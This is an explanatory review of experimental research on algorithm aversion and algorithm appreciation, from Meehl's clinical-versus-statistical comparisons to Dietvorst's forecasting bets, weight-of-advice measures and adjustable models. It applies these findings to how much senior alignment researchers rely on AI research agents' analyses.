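# Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation in expert judgment

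## How people weigh advice and how the weight is measured

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to rely on an algorithm less than on a human source that is no better. Algorithm appreciation is a tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is labeled as coming from an algorithm instead of a person. Psychologists have found both, mostly in experiments where people forecast an outcome or guess a quantity with some help. In AI safety, the findings bear on how much an AI agent's analysis should change a senior alignment researcher's view, and how much it will.

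Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that plans studies, runs them and writes up the results with little human help. Senior researchers decide which findings a team builds on, and many of their questions have no clear criterion of success, so a wrong analysis can go unnoticed for a long time. The term "algorithm" can cover such an agent. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe an algorithm as something that takes inputs, performs computations and generates an output, which may be a prediction, a synthesized analysis or a recommendation. Their definition includes both back-of-the-envelope calculations and language models, though they caution that the considerations for language models may differ.

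### Formulas against clinicians

The research began in 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man he counted how many of 21 background factors, such as the crime and the number of earlier offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every case.

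In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 comparisons of the two methods. In clinical prediction a person combines the information in their head, while statistical prediction uses an equation or a table to combine it. According to Grove and Meehl, the statistical method did as well or better in every comparison, though one had appeared to be a win for the clinicians until a later correction made it a tie.

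Even a crude formula can predict better than experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an attempt to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would later rate their psychology graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings correlated .19 with the professors' later ratings, although that figure rests on only 23 students. A regression formula with three inputs (test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college) reached .38. When Dawes put the three inputs on a common scale and added them, the correlation rose to .48.

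His explanation is that experts know what to look for but combine it badly. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. These ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the same doctors had coded did.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. According to Grove and Meehl, the clinicians in most of the studies had all the data used in the formula and more, while the formula never had extra data. Experience and years of training made little or no difference to how well clinicians did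 against the formula.

All of these comparisons use outcomes that somebody eventually recorded, such as a parole violation, a diagnosis or a grade. Often nobody knows whether a training method has removed a dangerous tendency from an AI system or only hidden it. The 136 studies therefore give no estimate of how good an AI agent's analysis is, but they give senior researchers reason to doubt that experience alone makes their reading of mixed evidence better than a mechanical one.

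Meehl's book caused considerable anxiety among clinicians and prompted a run of new comparisons, many by investigators (Meehl included) who hoped clinicians would do better. Dawes collected reactions to the findings over the years. When a dean learned that the formula's correlation was about .4 and the committee's about .2, he replied that "twice nothing is nothing." A university vice-president told Dawes that he had merely used poor judges. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor adopted a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, which no judge was known to have beaten, but dropped it because it "made obvious errors."

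Grove and Meehl offer several reasons for the resistance, including fear of losing work, professional self-image and attachment to theory. They put most of the blame on poor scientific education. However, they had taken a side in the dispute, and they did not test any of these reasons. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey noted that most writing on the causes rested on anecdote. They ran the experiments in which forecasters stopped betting on a model after seeing it err, much as the Ann Arbor hospital had done with its formula.

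### Two measures of reliance

The bet is one of the two standard measures. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had later performed. Before making ten paid forecasts, each participant chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would decide their bonus for all ten rounds. The bonus was a dollar for every forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual result. Real money gives people a reason to choose the source they believe in, but the bet does not distinguish someone who leans slightly towards the model from someone who is certain of it.

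The other measure comes from the judge-adviser procedure. A person (the judge) makes an estimate, receives advice, and then makes a second estimate. The weight on advice, or WOA, is the share of the distance to the advice that the person has travelled:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of advice (WOA) of 0 means that the judge ignored the advice, and a WOA of 1 means that the judge adopted it. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure in *Algorithm appreciation* to show that lay people gave advice more weight when it was labelled as an algorithm's. In one task, participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and were given 163 pounds as advice. A participant who first guesses 200 pounds, sees the advice and settles on 185 has a WOA of (185 − 200) / (163 − 200), or −15 / −37, which is about 0.41. The man weighed 164 pounds, so this participant's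 final estimate is 21 pounds off, whereas the advice was 1 pound off.

Weight of advice (WOA) is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice. A few people move away from the advice, which gives a value below 0, or past it, which gives a value above 1; Logg and colleagues reset these values to 0 and 1. A mean WOA of 0.35 may come from a group in which everybody moves about a third of the way to the advice, or from one in which 35% of people adopt it fully and the rest ignore it. This difference matters when deciding how much to check a team's work.

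Research findings are seldom a single number, but they often help people estimate one. A researcher might think it 30% likely that some training method removes a model's tendency to deceive. An agent's analysis gives an estimate of 70%, and the researcher ends at 42%, which is a WOA of 0.3. This can be calculated only if the researcher wrote down the 30% before reading the analysis, which people rarely do in ordinary work.

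The bet and the WOA can also give different results for the same person. Logg and colleagues point to earlier work in which people followed their intuitive judgment while acknowledging that another judgment was more likely to be correct. Such a person could praise an adviser, or even bet on one, and then barely change their own estimate.

### How far a person should move

Whether a WOA of 0.3 is too low depends on how good the advice is compared with the judge's own estimate. Let s1 be the typical spread (the standard deviation) of the judge's errors, s2 the spread of the adviser's errors, and r the correlation between the two. Assume for now that neither source runs high or low on average. A final estimate that puts weight w on the advice then has an error variance of

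(1 − w)² s1² + w² s2² + 2w(1 − w) r s1 s2

and the weight that makes this as small as possible is

w = (s1² − r s1 s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2 r s1 s2)

When the two spreads are equal, the formula gives 0.5 for any correlation below 1, which is why the usual benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person is to average the two estimates. If the adviser is twice as precise (s1 = 10, s2 = 5) and the errors are independent (r = 0), the best weight on the advice is 100 / 125, or 0.8. The judge's own estimate still gets a weight of 0.2, because its errors partly cancel the adviser's.

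If r = 0.5, the best weight is 75 / 75, or 1.0. At that correlation the judge's estimate is effectively the adviser's estimate plus noise, so it contributes nothing. At higher correlations the best estimate lies beyond the advice. This result is uncomfortable for an expert who has read the same literature as the adviser and shares its blind spots. Agreement between the two is then weak confirmation, and where they differ, the less precise one should defer to the other.

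The formula also shows when giving advice too little weight makes estimates much worse. If a judge always moves 35% of the way toward the advice, the adviser is equally good, their errors are independent and both spreads are 10, the final estimate has a spread of 7.4, only slightly above the 7.1 achieved with the best weight. If the adviser's spread is half as large, the same judge's final estimate has a spread of 6.7, compared with 4.5 for the best weight.

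If the advice is off by a constant amount b, then b² is added to the denominator. With s1 = 10, s2 = 5, r = 0 and a bias of 10, the best weight falls from 0.8 to 0.44. Bias may be the term that matters most for the senior researcher, since an agent's analysis could be precise and repeatable but slanted. Estimating b, or any of the other quantities, requires past cases with known answers. In a weight-guessing experiment, a set of scales provides them. On hard-to-supervise tasks, where people's judgment of the output is systematically flawed, the researcher has no such answers and must guess the inputs to the formula.

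Logg and colleagues report from earlier research that people move only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice on average, although moving 50% would serve them best. Psychologists use the term "advice discounting" for moving less than accuracy requires, whoever gives the advice.

People can show algorithm appreciation and still discount the algorithm's advice. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person and others that an algorithm had produced it from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34 against 0.24. But the one person's advice should have received about 0.5, and the experimenters estimated that the pooled advice should have received close to 1, so participants underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

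### Three reasons for not moving

People may give an algorithm's advice little weight because they distrust algorithms, because they distrust all advisers, or because they prefer their own view, even to advice they rate more highly. Researchers often do not distinguish these reasons. Only distrust of algorithms is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, and detecting it requires a comparison with a human adviser of equal quality. Many experiments instead ask people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgment.

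Logg and colleagues asked 403 participants to rank a U.S. state by its number of departing airline passengers. Beforehand, participants chose whose estimate would determine their pay. Of those choosing between a statistical model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those choosing between the model and themselves. Confidence in the model hardly differed between the groups (average ratings of 3.80 and 3.72), but participants rated their own estimates above a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53). The 22-point drop therefore reflects what people thought of themselves rather than a lower opinion of the model. Participants had seen no track record for either source, so the result applies only to first impressions.

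"Aversion" is also a loaded word, since it suggests a mistake. Sunstein and Gaffe distinguish three uses of it. People may prefer a human when the algorithm is known to do better, when nobody knows which does better, or when the human does better. The preference is clearly an error only in the first situation, and it seems sensible in the third. A researcher who hesitates to rely on an agent's analysis of an alignment problem is usually in the second situation.

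Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice. The same researcher can do both in one week and still give advice a reasonable weight on average. Comparing how people respond to different source labels does not detect either error, because it shows how they treat a source but not whether they were right to treat it that way.

Suppose a senior researcher moves 0.3 of the way towards an agent's analysis. Calling this algorithm aversion requires evidence that the researcher would have moved further if the same analysis had been attributed to a colleague. If the researcher would not have, efforts to build trust in AI would address the wrong cause. If the analysis is biased enough, moving 0.3 of the way is already too much.

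## Forecasters who stopped betting on a model after seeing its errors

Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake, and that this explains some of the resistance that Meehl and Dawes had met. They start with the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. The driver will usually shrug it off, but might stop using a GPS device that had suggested the same detour.

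### Five studies built around one bet

Studies 1, 2, 3a, 3b and 4 of the 2015 paper had 361, 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 participants, respectively. In Study 1, people in their early twenties did the MBA admissions task in a laboratory at the Wharton School. Each applicant's result was a percentile that gave equal weight to grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the first employer and progress at work two years after graduation. Participants saw eight facts about each applicant, including test scores and interview quality. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants read that analysts had built it from data on hundreds of past students.

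The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. Another saw the model make 15 forecasts and learned the true answers. A third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, with the true answers, while the control group skipped this stage. Everyone then bet on either the model or themselves to forecast for ten new applicants.

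Participants in Studies 3a and 3b were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who predicted a U.S. state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, they made one paid forecast, worth a dollar if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 4 used the MBA task again, but participants bet on the model or on a stranger. The experimenters matched each participant with someone from Study 1 and showed them exactly what that person had seen. Study 2 had no control group. All 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the experimenters varied the payment for accuracy.

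The model forecast better than the participants in every study. Its MBA forecasts correlated .53 with actual results, against .16 for the participants' forecasts, and people's average error was 15% to 29% larger than the model's. On the airline task, the correlations were .92 for the model and .69 for the participants, and people's errors were 90% to 97% larger. Choosing the worse forecaster cost little money, however. In Study 1, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' own forecasts $1.38.

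### How many people bet on the model

*Reproducing the original findings*, a chapter of online teaching notes, uses the public data to recompute how many people in Study 3b bet on the model. The share was 54% in the control group (145 of 267) and 60% among those who had seen only their own forecasts (157 of 261). It was 44% among those who had seen only the model's forecasts (111 of 253) and 42% among those who had seen both (106 of 255).

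People who had no feedback did not avoid the model, in line with the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues later reported. Prahl and Van Swol, in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, also failed to replicate a general preference for human advice over automated advice. The result that needs explaining in the 2015 paper is the drop of about 14 points between people who had not seen the model at work and those who had.

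The drop is most puzzling among people who saw both forecasters. Across the five studies, 610 of these 741 participants (83%) saw the model make smaller errors on average than the human, yet they were among the least likely to bet on it. The share varied by task. Based on the sample sizes in the paper's tests, 92 of 99 such participants in Study 3a saw the model win, but only 61 of 90 did in Study 1. The MBA model's lead was about 3.5 percentiles per forecast, which is too small to show reliably in 15 rounds. About a third of the Study 1 group therefore saw themselves do at least as well as the model, which makes a bet on themselves easier to understand.

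Dietvorst and colleagues repeated their tests without these people. The approximate drops below are estimated from the test statistics, assuming that about half of the participants in each study chose the model. Each drop is the difference between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model's results.

| Study | Task | Rival to the model | Drop, everyone who saw both | Drop, those who saw the model win |
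|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MBA success | Oneself | 40 points | 33 points |
| 3a | Airline ranks | Oneself | 13 points | 10 points |
| 3b | Airline ranks | Oneself | 16 points | 12 points |
| 4 | MBA success | A stranger | 24 points | 17 points |

In Study 3a, the drop among people who saw the model do better could be due to chance (p = .11), but the other three drops are statistically significant. The effect therefore holds despite the obvious objection, though it is considerably smaller in the airline studies than in Study 1.

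### An uneven loss of confidence

After the bet, participants rated their confidence in each forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, the control group gave the model 3.04, and people who had seen it err gave it 2.49. Confidence in their own forecasts differed much less, from 2.70 in the control group to 2.47 among people who had made 15 forecasts and seen the results, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this.

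Seeing a human perform lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4, where the human was a stranger. Confidence in the stranger fell from 3.11 to 2.79, and confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. These drops were much closer in size than those in Study 1. The stranger had made larger errors than the model, so people still judged the model more harshly than its record deserved. But part of the asymmetry in the other studies seems to come from people's leniency towards themselves. Study 4 is therefore the best evidence in the paper for algorithm aversion in the strict sense.

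Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, though the two results come from separate experiments. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm could replace. Senior researchers are in that position when an agent's analysis competes with their own reading of the same evidence.

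Lost confidence in the model does not fully explain why people bet against it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. In Study 3b, people who had seen both forecasters still rated the model higher than themselves (3.36 against 2.90), but 58% of them bet on themselves. People also gave their ratings after betting in every study. Someone who has just bet against a model has a reason to rate it poorly, so the ratings cannot show whether lost confidence caused the choice.

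Some of the lost confidence was justified. In Study 3b, the control group expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and people who had watched it make forecasts expected about 15. It got 6. In Study 1, the control group thought the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, and people who had watched it guessed 28%. The true figure was about 18%, judging by the average bonus.

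Practice also lowered people's expectations of themselves. In Study 3b, the number of states they expected to get exactly right fell from about 17 to about 8 after they saw their own results, though the true figure was about 2. This correction was proportionally as large as the one they made for the model. Participants who saw both forecasters correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks but overestimated the model's, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4. They still believed that the model was more accurate than they were, but most of them bet against it.

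### The appeal of a nearly perfect answer

People may bet on a forecaster that is worse on average because it might occasionally be exactly right. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020), Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti tested this idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. They found that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12.

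People may prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate model if each additional rank of error bothers them less than the last. Suppose the displeasure from a miss is proportional to the square root of its size. A model that is always 4 ranks off then causes 2 units of displeasure every time. A person who is exactly right half the time and 9 ranks off the other half has a larger average error (4.5 ranks) but causes only 1.5 units on average. Someone who feels errors this way will choose the person, even with a correct view of both track records.

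According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Dietvorst works, the two researchers found that when two models had the same average performance, participants preferred the one with the better chance of a perfect or near-perfect forecast, although it also made worse misses. In other experiments, the researchers varied how predictable the outcome was and let people choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. People were more likely to choose their own forecasts when the outcome was less predictable, even when they recognized that the algorithm did better on average. Dietvorst says human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything."

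This fits some of the 2015 results. The MBA task was much harder to predict than the airline task, and bets on the model dropped more there. But the two tasks also differed in their participants, number of practice rounds and payment, so the comparison is loose. The account would also explain why the dean told Dawes that doubling the admissions committee's accuracy did not matter, since the difference between two methods feels small when both miss by a wide margin.

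Other parts of the 2015 data fit less well with the idea that people simply bet on whichever forecaster has the better chance of perfection. In Study 3b, every group rated the model as more likely than themselves to make a perfect prediction, so most people should have stayed with it. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at the 795 people who individually held this belief, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform bet on it, against 55% of those who had. That 8-point gap is about half the size of the gap in the whole sample, which suggests that hopes of perfection explain only part of the effect. The split is only a rough guide, because feedback itself had changed who held the belief.

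The payment rules also rewarded gambling. In the airline studies, an error of 7 ranks or more earned nothing, so the person in the example above, who was exactly right half the time, would have earned 50 cents on average, while the model that was always 4 ranks off would have earned only 40. Preferring variable forecasts could therefore have been sensible, but Study 2 provides evidence against this as the main explanation. Its participants all saw both forecasters and were paid for coming within 5 percentiles, for coming within 20, or for a low average error. The last rule gives much less reason to gamble, yet people paid under it were about as likely to choose the model as those paid for coming within 5 percentiles.

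People who were paid for forecasting within 20 percentiles of the correct answer chose the model less often than the other groups. They were no less confident in the model, but they were more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67), presumably because the target looked easy.

Dietvorst has since offered another explanation, which covers the people who were equally confident in both forecasters and chose the human. According to Chicago Booth, he thinks people use human judgment by default and consider only whether an algorithm will meet some performance target. In one of his studies, participants stuck with human forecasts although they believed the algorithm would do better, because they had learned that it usually missed their goal. People could treat an AI agent's analysis the same way. A senior researcher who asks whether the analysis is good enough to settle a question will often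 reject it, even when the alternative is a colleague's hunch that would not settle it either.

People may also abandon a model because they doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies rated the model as better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but rated human forecasters as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Highlighting an algorithm's ability to learn reduced the aversion.

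Dietvorst expects something similar for machine learning, though he has not tested it. People might think a system that improves over time is more likely to make near-perfect forecasts than a fixed formula with the same record. If he is right, researchers might keep using an AI agent after errors that would have made them abandon a formula, which would be an advantage only if the agent actually improves.

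### Errors that users do not notice

Participants in the 2015 studies saw the true answer next to each forecast, so the model's errors were hard to miss. In Dijkstra's (1999) *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, subjects had to find the errors themselves. They received incorrect advice from an expert system, a program that bases its advice on stored rules, and 36 of the 71 subjects agreed with it every time.

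The subjects who always agreed reported less mental effort, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concludes that they hardly studied the advice and just trusted the system. He interprets this using a theory of persuasion in which people sometimes think through an argument and sometimes rely on surface cues, such as who is giving it. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga had found in an earlier experiment with 84 subjects (*Persuasiveness of expert systems*) that people judged expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same argument.

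The two experiments are compatible if algorithm aversion depends on errors that people notice. Dijkstra's subjects kept agreeing with the advice through a series of errors, but a person who hardly studies the advice does not discover that it is wrong, so their confidence does not fall. However, Dijkstra's subjects sorted themselves into the two groups by their own behaviour, so low effort may have caused the agreement, or people who already found the advice convincing may have seen no reason to make an effort.

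This combination is worse for a senior alignment researcher than either result alone. An agent's write-up might contain both a mislabelled chart, which any reader can spot, and a flaw in the experimental design that takes a week to find. The researcher could lose confidence in the agent because of the chart, yet accept an analysis with the design flaw on another day. Neither reaction would be based on how often the agent's conclusions are right.

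### Replications and weaker results

Dietvorst and colleagues disclose in a footnote that they had seen weaker results in similar studies before they ran Study 3a. They ran Study 3b, with about 250 people per group instead of 100, to make sure that the result of 3a was not due to chance, and they found the effect again. Because of the earlier weaker results, the 14-point drop in Study 3b is a safer estimate for the airline task than any figure from the smaller studies, and the 40-point drop in Study 1 may be partly due to chance or to the particular task.

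*Replication report resources*, from the same teaching notes as the re-analysis, lists only one published replication, which repeated Study 3b in 2021. It used the same airline task and model, with 438 online participants in the two conditions that repeated the original. Of those who got no feedback, 67% bet on the model, compared with 47% of those who got feedback on ten rounds of their own and the model's forecasts. This gap of about 20 points was larger than the original's 13, mostly because more people trusted the model at the outset.

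Other participants in the same experiment had only 12 seconds to make each forecast, and 56% of them bet on the model after feedback. Time pressure reduced their confidence in their own forecasts and left their confidence in the model about the same. Paying people a fixed amount and telling them to do their best made no reliable difference, and neither did letting them choose which data the model would use.

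Results are more mixed when people make a series of decisions. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller followed 87 people through successive forecasts after an otherwise good adviser had given bad advice. Their results did not confirm algorithm aversion, but with so few people they could easily have missed a moderate effect. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, Filiz and colleagues (2021) had participants forecast a share price over 40 rounds, with feedback and payment. According to *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, those participants learned to judge the limits of their own abilities better and used the algorithm more often.

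These studies suggest that the 2015 result may describe an early stage of experience with an algorithm. After ten or fifteen rounds, people can see that a model is imperfect, but they have perhaps not had enough time to accept that their own forecasts are worse. A researcher who works with the same agent for a year might get past that stage if somebody scores both the agent's conclusions and the researcher's.

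### What the bet cannot show

The participants were young people in a university laboratory and online workers, and probably few of them had a professional stake in forecasting MBA results or airline traffic. Experts may behave differently, and probably worse. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about the domain relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result.

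The model was also designed to outperform human forecasters, so every bet against it counted as a mistake. This makes it easy to measure how much aversion hurts performance, but the design can't show when people are right to drop an algorithm after an error. Participants had only the experimenters' word that the model was sophisticated. If it had been poor, losing confidence in it after 15 visible errors would have been good judgment. An experiment with both good and poor models could show whether people abandon the poor ones faster, as a senior researcher needs to do with AI agents of unknown quality.

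Participants had to hand over all ten forecasts to the model or none, although averaging their own estimate with the model's would often have been sensible. *Not So Averse After All*, a study of managerial forecasting, replaces this kind of test because such tests require people to abandon their own forecast in favour of the algorithm's. Researchers rarely face that choice with an agent's analysis, since they can accept one result, question another and rerun a third. Dietvorst and colleagues also left open whether aversion would persist if the algorithm were many times more accurate than the person.

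The most important difference from alignment research is that each forecast had a known answer, which participants learned within seconds. The asymmetry in the 2015 studies depends on that feedback. Without it, people judge an analysis by the errors they can find themselves, and experts find more errors in work they understand well. They may then distrust an agent most in the areas where they can best check it, and trust it most in the areas where they can't check it.

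## Forecasters who accepted a model they could adjust

In the 2015 paper's bet, people had to hand over every forecast to the model or none. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reasoned that people who reject a model because it is bound to err may accept it if they can adjust its forecasts when they suspect a mistake. They knew from earlier research that such adjustments often make forecasts worse, but thought that getting people to use the model at all could be worth the loss of accuracy.

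In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentiles of 20 real American high school seniors on a standardized maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and the number of friends who were not going to college. A statistical model made its predictions from the same nine facts, and participants were told that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. An average error of up to 5 percentiles earned a $5 bonus, and each further 5 percentiles of error reduced the bonus by $1.

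The experimenters randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group chose between their own forecasts and the model's unchanged forecasts. A second group had the same choice, but could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles. A third could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts completely. The last group was not given a choice between the two, but saw the model's forecast for each student and used it as much or as little as they liked.

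Only 32% of the first group chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust it by 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule half of its forecasts. Both groups, along with the people who could use the model freely, made smaller errors and earned more than the first group. People who could use the model freely made forecasts that were 8.2 percentiles away from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people in the first group, who never saw the model's forecasts before making their own. Seeing the model's number first seems to have anchored people to it and kept them from very large errors.

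### How little control was enough

Study 2 repeated the task with 816 online workers and varied how much they could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who could not adjust the forecasts, 47% chose the model. Among those who could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. The smallest allowance therefore raised the share by almost nine-tenths as much as the largest, and the differences between the three could easily be due to chance.

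The model's forecasts missed by an average of 17.5 percentiles. A person who could adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles could reduce the average error to 15.5 at best, which would raise the bonus by at most 10 cents. People therefore cannot have chosen the adjustable model mainly because they expected to make it much more accurate. They also used only part of their allowances, moving the forecasts by an average of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles in the three groups.

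Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome but care little how much. They tested only adjustment limits between 2 and 10 percentiles, so a limit of 1 or 20 might give a different result. They also did not measure the desire for control directly. People chose before seeing any of the model's forecasts, so the result could equally reflect a dislike of committing to forecasts they had not seen.

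A further experiment with 2,014 participants suggests that being able to adjust forecasts eases a general reluctance to hand over a decision, not just a reluctance to hand it to an algorithm. Some participants could choose a model's forecasts, and others could choose those of an earlier participant with the same stated average error. Permission to adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the choice of the model from 46% to 69%, and the choice of the person from 21% to 41%. With or without this permission, participants chose the model more often than the person.

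### Satisfaction and later use

The 818 online workers in Study 3 made two rounds of ten forecasts each. In the first round, the experimenters required half of them to use the model's forecasts unchanged, let a quarter adjust them by up to 10 percentiles and let a quarter adjust them freely. After learning their average error and their bonus, people chose whether to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them or rely on themselves in the second round. Some people could adjust the forecasts by only up to 10 percentiles, while others had no limit.

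People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process than those who could not, and limiting adjustments to 10 percentiles did not make them less satisfied. They were only slightly more confident that the process had worked well, and that difference could be due to chance.

Use of the model also remained high after the feedback. In every group, more than 80% of people used it in some form in the second round, and between 51% and 74% chose the adjustable version. Among those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unadjusted in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way.

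Dietvorst and colleagues point out a weakness in that last comparison. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own, so they received no evidence that they were worse than the model. The feedback was also gentler than in the 2015 studies, where people saw the model's errors one case at a time. And the second round came minutes after the first, so it is little evidence of whether someone would still accept the model after a month.

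### What the adjustments cost

Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, repeated the main comparison with 157 students at a German university, who forecast a share price that averaged about €100 over ten rounds. When students could not change the algorithm's forecasts, 44% chose to use it, compared with 69% when they could change each forecast by up to €5. A third group could instead decide beforehand how much weight the algorithm gave to investor sentiment, and 58% of them chose it. With about 52 people per group, the rise from 44% to 58% could be due to chance.

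Together, the two papers show how much accuracy people lost by adjusting the model and how much they gained by using it. The table gives average errors by the method people chose in the second round of Study 3 and in the share price experiment.

| Method chosen | Test scores (percentiles) | Share price (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Own forecasts | 24.50 | 18.28 |
| Model as it was | 18.20 | 13.40 |
| Model, adjusted within a limit | 17.90 | 13.52 |
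| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 | not tested |

Using the model untouched reduced the error on test scores by 6.3 percentiles. Adjusting it within the limit did not measurably increase the error, but adjusting it freely added 2.05 percentiles, about a third of the original reduction. In the share price experiment, using the model reduced the error by €4.88, and limited adjustment added back €0.12.

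These people picked their own methods, so the groups may have differed in skill. The first round of Study 3 is a cleaner comparison because the experimenters assigned the methods. People who adjusted freely made larger errors than those who used the model unchanged, but their average bonus was 18 cents, compared with 19. People who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as those who used it unchanged.

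A little algebra shows when such a trade pays off. Let G be the accuracy gained by using the untouched model, c the accuracy lost by adjusting it, p0 the share of people who accept the model as it is, and p1 the share who accept it when they can adjust it. The average error of the whole group falls if p1(G − c) is larger than p0·G, or in other words if

c < G(1 − p0 / p1)

With G = 6.3 and the shares from Study 2 (47% and 71%), adjustments can increase error by up to 2.1 percentiles before the benefit disappears. Limited adjustment increases it by much less than that. Free adjustment increases it by 2.05, so it would roughly break even. This calculation is only a guide because it combines shares from one experiment with errors from another, but it shows that the benefit depends heavily on how few people would otherwise have accepted the model. In Study 1 only 32% did, and everybody in the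 free group saw the model's forecasts. By the same formula, adjustments there could have increased error by 4.3 percentiles before the benefit disappeared.

### Algorithms that improve, and other remedies

Another approach is to address people's doubt that algorithms can learn from their mistakes, which Reich and colleagues identified as one source of the aversion. In *Watch Me Improve*, Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020) tested whether showing people a record of an algorithm's improvement removes that doubt.

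In one study, 452 online participants played a call centre manager who had to estimate the number of incoming calls on a given day. After eight practice rounds in which they saw the true answers, they made one paid estimate, received advice and revised their estimate. The advice was labelled as coming from either "Prediction Software" or an "Industry Expert", but the numbers were identical. Some participants first saw the adviser in the paid round. Others had already seen its estimates in the eight practice rounds, where its error either fluctuated around 5.5% or fell steadily from 12.0% to 4.5%.

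The software's mean weight on advice (WOA) was 0.75 among people who had not seen it at work, 0.40 among those who had watched it err without improving, and 0.64 among those who had watched it improve. The corresponding means for the expert were 0.58, 0.64 and 0.55. People gave the improving software much more weight than the version that did not improve, even though it had a higher average error overall (6.3%) and the two were equally accurate in the last practice round.

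That preference might be reasonable, since a falling error suggests that the next forecast will be good. It is less clear whether the extra weight helped. In a pretest, people working alone on a similar task also missed by 5.5% on average. If their errors were independent of the adviser's, the best weight would have been about 0.5. The demonstration of learning would then have moved people from relying slightly too little on the adviser to relying slightly too much.

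A label alone can have a similar effect. In *Preventing algorithm aversion*, Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with 1,167 participants, who had money at stake in a financial or healthcare task. Participants used algorithms with a "learning" label more than those without one. A label takes much less work to produce than a record of improvement, and a developer can attach it to any system.

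Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on remedies for algorithm aversion. They sorted the remedies by whether they changed the person, the algorithm or the context in which people meet the algorithm. The average effect was 0.23, and changes to the context worked best, with an effect of 0.55. These effects are the difference between two groups as a fraction of the typical spread between individuals. With an effect of 0.23, a random person who received the remedy would be less averse than a random person who did not about 56% of the time. With an effect of 0.55, this rises to about 65%, compared with 50% for a remedy that made no difference.

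The rise from 47% to 70% in Study 2 of the adjustment paper converts to an effect size of about 0.53 by a standard method, and the German replication to about 0.58. Letting people adjust the model is therefore more than twice as effective as the average remedy. Capogrosso and colleagues recommend further tests of two other changes to the setting: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and presenting the task as more objective. Neither change gives people new evidence about whether the algorithm is right in the case at hand.

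### When the advice is bad

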